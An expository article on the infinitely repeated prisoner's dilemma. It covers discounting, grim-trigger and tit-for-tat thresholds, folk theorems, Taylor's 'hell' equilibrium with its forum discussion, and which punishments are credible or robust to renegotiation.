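# The infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma: stable strategies, folk theorems and threats

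## The prisoner's dilemma, repeated without a known end

The prisoner's dilemma is a two-player game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they betray each other than if they cooperate. Self-interested players who meet only once have no reason to cooperate. In the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players meet repeatedly with no known last round, so each can reward or punish the other's earlier choices. Game theorists use the repeated game to model firms competing on price, or rival states deciding each year how much to spend on arms. Nobody enforces a contract in these cases, so any cooperation depends on how the players expect each other to act later.

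Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the RAND Corporation, and in early 1950 they had two colleagues play it a hundred times. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story that gave the game its name, in which a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers each a lighter sentence for confessing. Each suspect does better by confessing, but both do worse if both confess than if neither does. According to Steven Kuhn's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1997), John Nash distinguished the hundred-round game from one with no fixed end in his comments on Flood and Dresher's draft. He noted that players of the second game could be in equilibrium if each cooperated until the other defected and then defected forever.

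### The single game

Each player chooses to cooperate or to defect without knowing the other's choice. Axelrod (1984) used the payoffs below in *The Problem of Cooperation*, and many later writers have kept them. The row player's payoff comes first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

T = 5 is the temptation to defect on a cooperator, R = 3 is the reward for mutual cooperation, P = 1 is the punishment for mutual defection, and S = 0 is the payoff to the "sucker" who cooperates with a defector. Any payoffs with T > R > P > S give a prisoner's dilemma.

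If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 and cooperating earns 3. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defecting earns more whatever the other player does, so it strictly dominates cooperating. Two players who reason this way get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

Writers on the repeated game usually add a second condition, 2R ≥ T + S (Axelrod makes the inequality strict), which ensures that two players can't do better than mutual cooperation by taking turns defecting on each other. With the standard payoffs, a pair who alternate in this way earn 5 points a round between them, while mutual cooperation earns them 6. If T were 7, alternating would earn them 7, more than steady cooperation. The dominance argument uses only the order of the four payoffs, but this second condition and nearly everything that follows about repetition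 depend on their sizes.

Axelrod also assumes that the players cannot make enforceable threats or commitments, learn each other's moves in advance, or walk away. Nor can they change each other's payoffs, which already include whatever concern each has for the other. Each player has only the record of play between them to go on.

### A known last round

Repetition alone does not produce cooperation. Suppose two players know they will play the prisoner's dilemma, called the stage game, exactly 100 times. In round 100 no later rounds remain, so both defect. In round 99 they know that both will defect in round 100 whatever they do now. Cooperating in round 99 therefore cannot lead to cooperation in round 100, so both defect in round 99 too. The same reasoning applies to round 98 and every earlier round. This argument, called backward induction, works for any known number of rounds, however large.

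Backward induction assumes that each player is rational, knows that the other is, knows that the other knows it, and so on. It also assumes that each still expects a defection in the next round even after ninety rounds of unbroken cooperation. Kuhn describes several ways in which the conclusion fails without these assumptions. For instance, David Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982 that if players attach some probability to the other simply copying their moves, there are equilibria in which both cooperate until close to the end. Apart from the last few rounds, people behave in long games of fixed length much as they do in games of uncertain length. The backward induction argument is still decisive for ideally rational players with common knowledge of one another's rationality.

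If the players don't know which round is last, they may have no round from which to start the induction. But Gregory Kavka pointed out in 1983 that a commonly known upper limit on the number of rounds is enough to bring the argument back. In Kuhn's illustration, a shopkeeper and a customer cannot make more than one sale a second or live for a thousand years, so they can be sure of fewer than a million million transactions and can start the induction from that limit. The induction can also work without a limit if the chance of meeting again falls in a way that both players can calculate. They can then find a round after which the future is too unlikely to outweigh the gain from defecting now, and start the induction there.

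The standard model avoids both problems by assuming that the game continues after every round with the same probability, however many rounds the players have already played. No round is certain to be the last, and the expected number of remaining rounds stays the same. This is plainly an idealisation of a relationship between two mortal people. Kuhn defends it by arguing that the alternative is also implausible, since it requires the shopkeeper and the customer each to compute the exact day on which their dealings will stop being worth protecting, and to know that the other has computed it too.

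### What the discount factor means

The discount factor, δ, is a constant between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of the next round relative to the present one. Axelrod gives two reasons why the future counts for less, and δ can represent either. It can measure patience, in which case a point in the next round is worth δ points now and a point in the round after that is worth δ². It can also be the probability that there will be a next round. A player who maximises expected payoff makes the same calculation either way. If both reasons apply, δ is the product of the two numbers. For example, a player who values the next round at 0.95 of this one, and who thinks it 90% likely to take place, should use δ = 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855.

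On the second reading δ also fixes how long the game lasts on average. The first round is certain, the second has probability δ, the third δ², and the expected number of rounds is the sum

1 + δ + δ² + δ³ + … = 1/(1 − δ).

With δ = 0.9, a game lasts ten rounds on average. *Examining Spillovers between Long and Short Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma Games* describes a laboratory design with δ = 7/8 for long games, which last eight rounds on average, and δ = 1/8 for short ones, which last 1.14. Actual lengths vary widely. At δ = 0.9, one game in ten stops after the first round, and about one in 170 reaches round 50. A pair who have played 49 rounds can still expect ten more, counting the one they are about to play, just as they could at the start.

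Discounted totals are hard to compare across values of δ because a larger δ makes every total larger. A steady 3 points a round adds up to 30 at δ = 0.9 but only 5 at δ = 0.4. The usual remedy is to multiply the total by (1 − δ), which gives the average payoff. A steady 3 points a round then has an average payoff of 3 for any δ. The average payoff is a weighted average in which the first round has weight 1 − δ, the second (1 − δ)δ, and so on. The first round therefore has 60% of the weight at δ = 0.4 and 10% at δ = 0.9.

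A game that ends at an unknown time is different from one that never ends. The first ends sooner or later with probability one. In the second, if the players do not discount, total payoffs are infinite and useless for comparison, so theorists use the limit of the average payoff per round as the number of rounds grows. No finite stretch of play affects that limit, so a player could lose the first million rounds without lowering their payoff, and a single profitable defection adds nothing in itself. Sorin, in the *Handbook of Game Theory*, analyses the infinitely repeated game, the discounted game and the game of n rounds separately. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, treat "infinitely repeated game with discounting" as another name for a game that continues with probability δ, which is common usage. The mathematics is the same, but the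 threshold worked out below applies only to the discounted game. Without discounting, players are in effect completely patient, so there is no threshold.

### Strategies and equilibria

Instead of picking a single move, as in the stage game, a player in the repeated game picks a strategy, which is a rule that gives a move, or a probability of each move, after every possible history of play. Each round has four possible outcomes, so there are four histories after one round and sixteen after two. A strategy that never randomises specifies one move for the first round and one for each history that leads to another round. There are therefore 32 such strategies in a two-round game and more than two million in a three-round game. With no last round, there are infinitely many.

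Kuhn's table in *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supplement, lists more than two dozen named strategies and families of strategies. The theory mostly uses five of them. The right-hand column shows how each responds to an opponent who defects once, early on, and otherwise cooperates.

| Strategy | Rule | After one defection by the other player |
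|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperate whatever has happened | Goes on cooperating |
| Always defect | Defect whatever has happened | Goes on defecting, as before |
| Grim trigger | Cooperate until anyone defects, then defect for ever | Defects for ever |
| Tit for tat | Cooperate first, then copy the other player's last move | Defects once, then cooperates again |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Cooperate first; repeat the last move if it earned T or R, change it if it earned P or S | Defects, and keeps defecting while the other cooperates |

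The last entry arises because a player using win-stay, lose-shift who has just earned 0 switches to defection, earns 5 against a cooperator, and then has no reason under the rule to switch back. If both players follow the rule, an accidental defection by one of them has a milder effect. Both defect in the next round, earn 1 each, and then return to cooperation.

A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. If both players always defect, they are in a Nash equilibrium at every value of δ. Neither player's choices affect what the other does later, so each does best by defecting in every round. For large δ there are also infinitely many other equilibria, including some in which the players cooperate.

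Nash equilibrium tests a strategy only along the path that play follows. Suppose a player's rule is to defect in every round unless they have ever cooperated twice, in which case they cooperate from then on. Against an opponent who always defects, the exception never applies, and the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. But if the player had somehow cooperated twice, following the rule would earn them 0 in every later round when 1 was available. Reinhard Selten's stricter concept, subgame-perfect equilibrium, excludes such cases by requiring the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium after every history, including histories that should never occur. In the game of known length, the only subgame-perfect equilibrium is for both players always to defect. The textbook chapter *Repeated Games* proves that repeating an equilibrium of the stage game is always subgame-perfect, so always defecting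 is also a subgame-perfect equilibrium in the game of unknown length.

### The grim-trigger threshold

Whether cooperation can also be an equilibrium depends on δ, and grim trigger is the simplest case to calculate. If both players follow it, they cooperate for ever and each player's average payoff is 3.

Now let one player defect in the first round. That round earns 5. The other player defects from the second round on, and the best reply to permanent defection is to defect as well, for 1 point a round. The first round has weight 1 − δ in the average and all later rounds together have weight δ, so the average payoff from defecting is

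5(1 − δ) + 1·δ = 5 − 4δ.

Cooperation holds if 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, that is, if δ ≥ 1/2. In letters, the condition is

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The numerator is the one-off gain from defecting, and the denominator is the difference in payoff between a round of successful defection and a round of punishment. The condition is the same whether a player waits until round 10 or round 100 to defect, because the remaining game is always the same.

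| δ | Expected rounds | Cooperate for ever | Defect at once | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.67 | 3 | 3.4 | Defect |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | Equal |
| 0.75 | 4 | 3 | 2 | Cooperate |
| 0.9 | 10 | 3 | 1.4 | Cooperate |

At δ = 0.4, the defector's first-round gain of 2 points exceeds the discounted value of the later losses. At δ = 0.9, defecting yields a discounted total of 14, against 30 for cooperating. With these payoffs, a defection gains 2 points once and costs 2 points in each later round, so players should cooperate if they expect at least one more round on average. The threshold changes with the payoffs. In the laboratory games with δ = 7/8 and 1/8, mutual cooperation paid 4 instead of 3 and the other payoffs were standard. The formula then gives a threshold of 1/4, and the short games, with δ = 1/8, fall below it.

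At or above the threshold, the grim-trigger pair is also subgame-perfect. The same calculation applies in every round until somebody defects, and after that both players always defect, which is itself an equilibrium. Below 1/2, no other strategy can keep both players cooperating in every round. A player who always defects gets at least 1 point a round whatever the other does, so no punishment can be harsher than grim trigger's.

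### Why no strategy is best

In the stage game, defection is the best move against any opponent. Axelrod proved that if δ is large enough, the repeated game has no strategy that is best against every opponent. Against a player who always defects, the only best course is to defect in every round; at δ = 0.9, grim trigger earns 0.9, slightly less than the 1 from always defecting, because it cooperates in the first round. Against grim trigger, the best course is never to defect, which earns 3. Defecting from the first round earns 1.4, and cooperating for a while before defecting also earns less than 3. These two opponents call for different moves in the first round, before any history exists to tell them apart. Against a player who always cooperates, permanent defection is again best, earning 5 a round. Axelrod contrasts this with chess, where a player can safely assume that the opponent will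 make the most feared move. A player who assumes that here will expect defection, defect in turn, and never find out whether the other would have cooperated. Even tit for tat's wins in Axelrod's computer tournaments were against the particular programs that other people had submitted. Which strategy is best therefore depends on who the opponents are, or how likely each kind of opponent is.

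## Folk theorems and the range of stable outcomes

Grim trigger can keep two players cooperating if δ is at least 1/2. The same threat can hold them to other arrangements, including some that are very unequal and some that are bad for both. A folk theorem describes the range of payoffs that patient players can sustain in equilibrium. The name dates from the 1950s, when many game theorists knew the result but nobody had published it. Roger Myerson later suggested "general feasibility theorem" as a more descriptive name.

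### Feasible payoffs and the minmax payoff

A pair of average payoffs is feasible if it is a weighted average of the four payoff pairs in the stage game. On a graph with one player's payoff on each axis, the feasible pairs fill a four-sided figure with corners at (3, 3), (5, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 5). For example, if both players cooperate in half the rounds, and player 1 defects while player 2 cooperates in the other half, player 1 averages 4 and player 2 averages 1.5. The pair (4, 1.5) is therefore feasible, but no pattern of play can give both players 4.

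Some feasible payoff pairs cannot be equilibria, because each player can secure a certain payoff without the other's help. A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff the other player can force on them when they respond as well as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best reply earns 5 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, so each player's minmax payoff is 1, which the other player can enforce by defecting.

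If we remove every payoff pair that gives either player less than 1, the remaining region has corners at (1, 1), (3, 3), (13/3, 1) and (1, 13/3). Roemheld (2013) draws this region for the same payoffs in *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief Zero Determinant strategies in iterated 2x2 games*. One player can get as much as 13/3 (about 4.33), but only if the other gets 1, the payoff from mutual defection.

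### The theorem and its proof

The basic theorem for discounted games covers every feasible pair of payoffs that gives each player strictly more than the minmax payoff. For each such pair, the repeated game has a Nash equilibrium with those average payoffs whenever δ is below 1 but close enough to it. The simplest way to reach the payoffs exactly is to let the players see a shared random signal, such as a coin toss, before each round and choose their moves by it. *Repeated Games* includes such a signal. Without one, patient players can get as close to the payoffs as they like by repeating a fixed pattern of moves.

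The proof begins with an agreed path of play. For the target (4, 1.5), player 1 defects and player 2 cooperates in odd rounds, and both cooperate in even rounds. The proof then specifies that if either player departs from this path, both defect for ever as punishment.

It remains to find a δ high enough that nobody wants to depart. Let g be what a player would gain by departing in the current round, v the average payoff from the next round on if both keep to the path, and m the minmax payoff. A departure gains g once and then replaces v with m, so the player stays on the path if

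(1 − δ)g ≤ δ(v − m), that is, if δ ≥ g/(g + v − m).

As δ approaches 1, v approaches the long-run average payoff from any point in the pattern. The target gives each player more than m, so v − m stays positive and some δ below 1 satisfies the inequality. With steady cooperation, g = 2, v = 3 and m = 1, which gives grim trigger's threshold of 1/2.

In the unequal example, player 2 is most tempted to defect in the even rounds. Cooperating earns player 2 an average of 3/(1 + δ) from that point, since player 1 exploits player 2 in the next round. Defecting earns an average of 5 − 4δ. At δ = 0.8, cooperating earns 1.67 and defecting earns 1.8, so player 2 defects. At δ = 0.9, cooperating earns 1.58 and defecting earns 1.4, so player 2 cooperates. The two payoffs are equal at δ ≈ 0.843. This is the threshold for the whole arrangement, because player 2 accepts exploitation in the odd rounds if δ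 ≥ 1/2 and player 1 keeps to the arrangement if δ is at least about 0.37. The arrangement is harder to sustain than equal cooperation because player 2 has so little to lose if it collapses.

Sorin (1986), in *On Repeated Games with Complete Information*, proves the discounted theorem the same way for any target. He approximates the target by a cycle in which each outcome occurs in a whole number of rounds, then raises δ until the order of the rounds within the cycle hardly affects the average.

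### How the versions differ

In the original folk theorem of the 1950s, the other players punish anyone who deviates by holding them to their minmax payoff forever. This threat supports a Nash equilibrium, but not always a subgame-perfect one, because in some games carrying it out would hurt the punishers and give them a reason to stop.

James Friedman avoided this difficulty in 1971 by using a milder punishment. After a deviation, players switch permanently to a Nash equilibrium of the stage game. No player can gain by abandoning the punishment, so the strategies are subgame-perfect. The theorem then covers only payoffs that are better for every player than that equilibrium, which may be a smaller set than those above the minmax payoff.

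Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, and separately Ariel Rubinstein, studied players who do not discount the future. If such players care only about their long-run average payoff, a punishment of any finite length does not lower the punishers' payoffs. They can punish a player who leaves the agreed path for long enough to cancel the gain from leaving, then return to the path. The running average may not converge, so theorists often use its limit inferior, roughly the lowest level to which it keeps returning. *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies* (Dargaj and Simonsen, 2020) defines payoffs this way.

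Rubinstein also analysed the overtaking criterion, a stricter standard under which a player prefers one stream of payoffs to another if the first stream's running total eventually pulls ahead by some fixed amount and stays ahead. Even a single lost point then matters, so a player can lose by punishing another. The players enforce the punishment by also punishing anyone who fails to take part.

In 1986, Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin showed that patient players can also use minmax punishments when they discount future payoffs. With two players, after a deviation each holds the other to the minmax payoff for a limited number of rounds before both return to the agreed path. Any deviation during the punishment restarts it. With three or more players, those who carried out a punishment receive a slightly higher payoff afterwards. This requires a game whose payoffs vary enough to reward one player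 without rewarding everyone.

These differences hardly matter in the prisoner's dilemma. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the stage game, and it gives each player 1, the minmax payoff. Friedman's punishment is therefore the harshest possible, and no player can gain by refusing to carry it out, so the more elaborate punishments cannot enlarge the region.

A prisoner's dilemma of known length has no such range of outcomes. Sorin proves that if a stage game's only equilibrium payoffs are the minmax payoffs, then every Nash equilibrium of the game of n rounds has those payoffs too. This is stronger than backward induction, which establishes only the subgame-perfect case. In the last round in which the players are meant to do something other than defect, one of them can gain by defecting, because the other can't threaten to make the later rounds any worse. Jean-Pierre Benoît and Vijay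 Krishna proved a folk theorem for games of known length, but it requires each player to have some stage-game equilibrium that gives that player more than the minmax payoff. Players can then threaten to withhold that equilibrium near the end.

### What players can sustain at a fixed δ

Folk theorems concern players who are patient enough, but a real relationship has a particular discount factor δ. If δ is the probability that the same players will meet again, an analyst usually cannot move it closer to 1, as *An Approximate Subgame-Perfect Equilibrium Computation Technique for Repeated Games* (2010) points out. Knowing which equilibrium payoffs are possible at each value of δ is therefore useful.

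Steady cooperation is not the easiest alternative to mutual defection. Suppose the players take turns exploiting each other: player 1 defects and player 2 cooperates in round 1, they swap roles in round 2, and so on. Any departure leads to permanent mutual defection. The player whose turn it is to defect is already making the best move in that round. The other could also defect and earn 1 for ever, but by cooperating earns 0 now, 5 next time, then 0 again. The average payoff from this sequence is 5δ/(1 + δ), which is at least 1 if

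5δ ≥ 1 + δ, that is, if δ ≥ 1/4.

Turn-taking is therefore stable at half the δ that grim trigger needs for steady cooperation. A player who defects from mutual cooperation gains 2 points at once. Under turn-taking, the player whose turn it is to cooperate faces a defector, so defecting would gain only 1 point and give up the payoff of 5 due in the next round.

At δ = 1/4, the player who defects first averages 5/(1 + δ) = 4, while the other averages 1, no more than mutual defection would give. The advantage of defecting first shrinks as the players become more patient. The average payoffs are 3.33 and 1.67 at δ = 1/2, and 2.63 and 2.37 at δ = 0.9.

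When δ is below 1/4, mutual defection is the only equilibrium. This follows from Sorin's formula for the critical discount factor, and his argument can be adapted to the standard payoffs. A player who cooperates gives up at least 1 point in the current round, whatever the other does. A player will do this only if the average payoff from the next round on exceeds 1 by at least (1 − δ)/δ. The players' joint surplus is what they earn together above the 2 points that mutual defection pays them. A round with one cooperator adds 3 points and a round with two adds 4, so cooperation never adds more than 3 points per cooperator. It follows that the joint surplus at any point in the game is at most 4δ times the surplus the players expect one round later. If δ is below 1/4, any surplus would have to grow without limit. Payoffs are bounded, so the surplus must be zero.

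In *The graph of prisoners' dilemma supergame payoffs as a function of the discount factor*, Stahl (1991) studied how the set of equilibrium payoffs changes with δ. For the standard payoffs, a direct calculation gives the exact set of subgame-perfect payoffs when the players share a random signal but do not otherwise randomise.

| δ | Average payoffs that the players can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below 1/4 | Only (1, 1) |
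| From 1/4 to just below 1/2 | Every pair in the triangle with corners (1, 1), (4, 1) and (1, 4) |
| 1/2 and above | Every pair in the region with corners (1, 1), (13/3, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 13/3) |

The set grows in two jumps as δ rises. When δ is below 1/2, the players can never both cooperate in the same round, because each would need an average payoff of at least 5 − 4δ, which is more than 3, and they cannot both average more than 3. Together they can earn at most 5 points a round, when one exploits the other. At δ = 1/2, mutual cooperation becomes possible and the whole region becomes available, including its most unequal corner, (13/3, 1). To reach that corner, player 1 defects while player 2 cooperates in the first round, and then a coin toss decides whether they cooperate for ever or repeat the procedure. Player 2 expects an average of 2 after the first round, which at δ = 1/2 is just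 enough to make being exploited as good as permanent defection.

Without a shared signal, players who don't randomise need more patience to reach every payoff in the region. The hardest payoffs to reach lie along its upper edge, where neither player can gain unless the other loses. If play starts with mutual cooperation, player 2 must receive at least 5 − 4δ. If it starts with player 1 exploiting player 2, player 2 can receive at most 3δ. At δ = 0.6 these limits are 2.6 and 1.8, and no pattern of play on the edge gives player 2 a payoff between them. The gap closes at δ = 5/7, or about 0.714. The last pair of payoffs to become available in the standard game is about (3.57, 2.14), which is fairly modest inequality. Berg and Kärki (2018), in *Critical Discount Factor Values in Discounted Supergames*, look for the corresponding value of δ in every symmetric game with two players and two moves.

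More patience can even lower the best payoff available to one player if play has to be efficient, meaning that no other outcome would make one player better off without hurting the other. Mailath, Obara and Sekiguchi (2000), in *The Maximum Efficient Equilibrium Payoff in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, found this in a game with T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1. At δ = 1/2, a favoured player can average 1.5 by defecting once while the other cooperates, after which both cooperate for ever. This path yields 2 − δ, which falls as δ rises because the first round counts for less, and is about 1.3 just below δ = 0.707. At δ = 0.707, the other player becomes willing to accept two such rounds, and the favoured player's payoff jumps back to 1.5. All the efficient payoffs above the minmax level are available only once δ reaches 3/4.

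Private randomisation can produce equilibrium payoffs that fixed patterns of play cannot. Sorin worked out the complete set of Nash equilibrium payoffs for a version with R = 4 and δ = 1/4, the discount factor at which steady cooperation and turn-taking both become stable. In one family of equilibria, each player cooperates in the first round with some probability. If both cooperate, they continue to do so, and if both defect, they continue to defect. If only one defects, they take turns cooperating, starting with the player who defected. Each player then averages 4 if the other cooperated in the first round and 1 if the other defected, whatever their own first move was. Neither therefore gains by changing their probability of cooperating, and different probabilities yield every pair of payoffs between 1 and 4. No equilibrium yields payoffs in two thin strips of the feasible region above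 the minmax payoffs, except on the strips' edges along the minmax lines.

### A terrible equilibrium

Folk theorems apply to bad outcomes as much as to good ones. Jessica Taylor illustrates this with one hundred prisoners who each have a dial that runs from 30 to 100. The temperature in degrees Celsius is the average of their settings, and they all want it as low as possible. In a single round, each prisoner does best by choosing 30 whatever the others choose, and the group does best when everyone chooses 30, so they have no conflict of interest, unlike the players in a prisoner's dilemma.

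In Taylor's equilibrium, all the prisoners choose 99. If anyone chooses less than the prescribed setting, the prescribed setting in the next round is 100 for everyone, including those who kept to the rule. Otherwise it is 99. When the other ninety-nine prisoners choose 100, a prisoner's best choice is 30, which gives 99.3 degrees, the minmax payoff expressed as a temperature. A steady 99 is slightly cooler, so it falls within the range of the folk theorem for players who do not discount.

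Friedman's theorem does not cover this case, because its players would punish by returning to 30, which everyone would welcome. Fudenberg and Maskin's theorem for three or more players does not cover it either, because all the prisoners feel the same temperature, so nobody can reward only the punishers. With discounting, the equilibrium therefore has to be checked separately.

If one prisoner chooses 30 when the rule prescribes 99, the temperature falls by 0.69 degrees to 98.31, but the next round is 1 degree hotter than it would have been. If the rule prescribes 100, choosing 30 lowers the temperature by 0.7 degrees to 99.3, but the next round is at 100 instead of 99. A prisoner therefore has no reason to depart in either situation if δ ≥ 0.7. In a discounted game, a player who cannot gain from any single departure cannot gain from a series of them, so these two comparisons are enough to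 show that the rule is subgame-perfect.

Many readers found the example absurd. *Explaining “Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems”*, a post on the forum LessWrong, restates it with a different punishment, in which everyone chooses 100 forever if anyone deviates. One commenter objected that nobody would have a reason to carry out the threat. The objection is correct for that version, since a prisoner who chose 30 during the punishment would be cooler and could not make the future worse. It does not apply to Taylor's version, because there the prisoners can return to 99 only after they have all chosen 100 for a round.

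The equilibrium is much less stable when prisoners deviate as a group. If two prisoners choose 30 in every round, the temperature during the punishment is 98.6, and both are better off than at 99. According to *Milder temperature makes a hell stable*, even a single prisoner who always chooses 30 can break the equilibrium, because this keeps the punishment permanently at its maximum. The others can then choose 30 without making the punishment worse, and each who does so lowers the temperature by another 0.7 degrees.

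The same post answers its own objection with a lower starting temperature. The prisoners might begin at 89 and raise the prescribed setting by one degree for each person who departed from it in the previous round, up to 100. Ten stubborn prisoners would then face a temperature of 92.1, hotter than if they had complied. This arrangement is sturdier because it has room to increase the punishment, but a group of at least sixteen could still break it. If they chose 30 permanently, the temperature would stay below 89 even with everyone else following the rule.

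Critics also asked why anyone would start at 99. One commenter simulated agents that chose among four strategies (always 30, always 100, a random setting, and Taylor's rule), favoring those that had earned more. In all ten runs, every agent ended up choosing 30 within 10,000 steps. Each agent started with a randomly picked strategy, so the simulation is evidence that such learners are unlikely to arrive at 99, but it does not show how long they would stay there if they all began with Taylor's rule.

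Other commenters suggested how people might end up in such a position. A ruler could impose the rule, or a high setting might once have been useful because the place was freezing, and people might have kept punishing low settings after conditions changed. Some taboos may have survived this way. These explanations make the example less strange, but they rely on history or authority that the theorem does not include. The willingness to punish could also disappear unnoticed, because as long as nobody breaks the rule, a prisoner who would refuse to punish gets the same payoff as one who would punish.

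Taylor also concluded that adding punishments to a game makes more bad equilibria possible, but not more good ones. This is plausible for completely patient players in a prisoner's dilemma, who can already sustain mutual cooperation, but too strong for less patient players. If an additional move could hold a defector to a payoff of −3 instead of 1, and players believed the threat, steady cooperation would require δ ≥ 1/4 instead of 1/2.

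### Which equilibrium will occur

For two players with δ = 0.9 and the standard payoffs, steady cooperation at 3 points each and steady defection at 1 point each are both equilibria. In another equilibrium, player 1 defects for ten rounds while player 2 cooperates, and then both cooperate forever, with average payoffs of about 4.30 and 1.05. Player 2 accepts this because refusing would lead to permanent defection and an average of 1. The folk theorem gives no reason to expect any one of the three. Roemheld stresses that it shows only that players can reach these payoffs in equilibrium.

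Nash equilibrium takes each player's expectations about the other as given. It doesn't explain how two people came to expect cooperation, turn-taking or ten rounds of exploitation. The economist Franklin Fisher similarly argued that economists can't predict prices in an industry with only a few large firms from costs and demand alone, because many prices are consistent with equilibrium. They also need to know the context in which the firms deal with one another, he said.

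## Which punishments are believable

The equilibria described so far depend on punishments that never happen as long as both players keep to their agreement. A player tempted to defect therefore has to predict whether the other would punish. If the other would do better by letting the defection pass, the tempted player has no reason to fear the threat.

Tit for tat involves threats of this kind. Suppose both players use it with δ = 0.9, and player 1 defects once. In the next round player 2 retaliates while player 1, copying player 2's last move, cooperates. They then swap roles every round for ever. From the retaliation on, player 2 averages 5/(1 + δ) = 2.63. If player 2 cooperated instead, mutual cooperation would resume at once and player 2 would average 3. Player 1 can work out that player 2 does better by forgiving the defection. A forgiven defection earns player 1 5 points once and 3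 in every later round, an average of 3.2, compared with 3 from cooperating throughout.

### Testing tit for tat after every history

Subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such threats, but checking it directly would mean comparing every possible plan after every possible history. The one-shot deviation test, already applied to Taylor's prisoners, is much shorter. It checks whether a player could gain, after any history, by making one different move and then returning to the strategy. To see why this is enough, suppose that no single departure raises a player's payoff but some series of them does. Discounting makes payoffs in the distant future negligible, so the series would still raise the payoff if the player returned to the strategy after enough rounds. The last departure in this shortened series is a single departure, which gains nothing, so the player can drop it without loss. Dropping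 the others in the same way, from last to first, leads back to the original strategy, which must therefore be at least as good as the shortened series.

Tit for tat responds only to the previous round, so there are four cases to test. The opening round is the same as a round after mutual cooperation.

| Previous round | Next move under tit for tat | Average from following it | Average from departing once | Following it is best if |
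|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | Cooperate | 3 | 5/(1 + δ) | δ ≥ 2/3 |
| Only the other player defected | Defect | 5/(1 + δ) | 3 | δ ≤ 2/3 |
| Only this player defected | Cooperate | 5δ/(1 + δ) | 1 | δ ≥ 1/4 |
| Both defected | Defect | 1 | 5δ/(1 + δ) | δ ≤ 1/4 |

If both players follow tit for tat, they only meet the first case, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium when δ is at least 2/3. Defecting forever against tit for tat stops being profitable at δ = 1/2, but alternating between defection and cooperation remains profitable up to 2/3. Subgame perfection fails because of the second and fourth cases. Above 2/3, the victim of a lone defection does better by forgiving it. Above 1/4, a player caught in mutual defection does better by cooperating, which earns 0 now but 5 in the next round. The first two conditions hold together only at δ = 2/3 and the last two only at δ = 1/4, so with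 the standard payoffs tit for tat is not subgame-perfect at any δ.

Kalai, Samet and Stanford (1988), in *A Note on Reactive Equilibria in the Discounted Prisoner's Dilemma*, derived the exact conditions under which tit for tat is subgame-perfect for any payoffs. For two players with the same δ, these conditions are T + S = R + P and δ = (T − R)/(T − P). If the temptation payoff T were 4 instead of 5, tit for tat would be subgame-perfect only at δ = 1/3. At that value, every sequence of moves is an equally good reply to tit for tat, so a player is indifferent between following it and departing from it.

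The same difficulty affects any strategy that responds only to the other player's moves. Kalai and colleagues proved that if one player uses such a strategy, and the pair of strategies remains subgame-perfect when the other player's discount factor changes slightly, then both players always defect. Suppose player 2 responds only to player 1's moves. Player 2 then follows the same plan after any two histories that differ only in player 2's own moves, so player 1's best reply must earn the same total after both. Since these totals agree over a range of discount factors, player 1's payoffs must agree in every round. The four possible payoffs are all different, so the moves must agree too. Player 2's past moves therefore have no effect on later play, and player 2 does best to defect. To avoid this, a strategy has to distinguish a player who defects first from one who defects in response.

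### One punishment path per player

Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, described an equilibrium by the path that play is meant to follow and one punishment path for each player. If a player departs from any of these paths, play moves to the start of that player's punishment path. A player who departs during their own punishment therefore restarts it, and a player who refuses to punish someone else begins their own. Abreu proved that, with two players, three such paths are enough to support any path of play that can occur in a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which players don't randomize.

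The proof replaces whatever punishments an equilibrium uses with the harshest believable ones. The harshest believable punishment for a player is the subgame-perfect equilibrium that gives that player the lowest payoff, which Abreu showed always exists with discounting. Suppose an equilibrium punishes player 1 differently for different offences. Using player 1's worst equilibrium as the punishment every time can only make departures less attractive, so the original path is still an equilibrium path. The worst equilibrium's own path is also an equilibrium path, so the same few punishments deter departures from it. Small and large offences can carry the same penalty because a severe enough penalty deters both.

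In the prisoner's dilemma, permanent mutual defection is the worst equilibrium for both players, so the same punishment path can be used against either one. Other games need a separate path for each player, because holding one player to the minmax payoff may also lower the payoff of the player who does it. Even in the prisoner's dilemma, there are reasons to punish each player differently.

### Why the players might forgive

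After a defection, grim trigger leaves both players with 1 point a round when both could have 3. If player 1 defects and then suggests that they forget about it, player 2 gains by agreeing. But if both players expect this, a defector earns 5 once and then goes back to 3, so grim trigger no longer deters defection. Subgame perfection doesn't rule out such threats because it only considers departures by one player at a time, and forgiving takes both. A review of van Damme's article *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1989) describes this as a general weakness of the usual proof of the folk theorem. The punisher punishes only to avoid being punished in turn, and often both players would prefer some other continuation.

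A punishment that benefits the punisher does not have this weakness. Suppose a player who defects must cooperate in the next round while the other player defects, after which both cooperate again. If the offender defects during this penance, the penance starts again in the following round. If both players break the rule in the same round, they ignore both violations.

A player who defects from mutual cooperation earns 5 and then 0, where cooperating would have earned 3 and then 3. The later rounds are the same either way, so nobody gains by defecting if

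3 + 3δ ≥ 5, that is, if δ ≥ 2/3.

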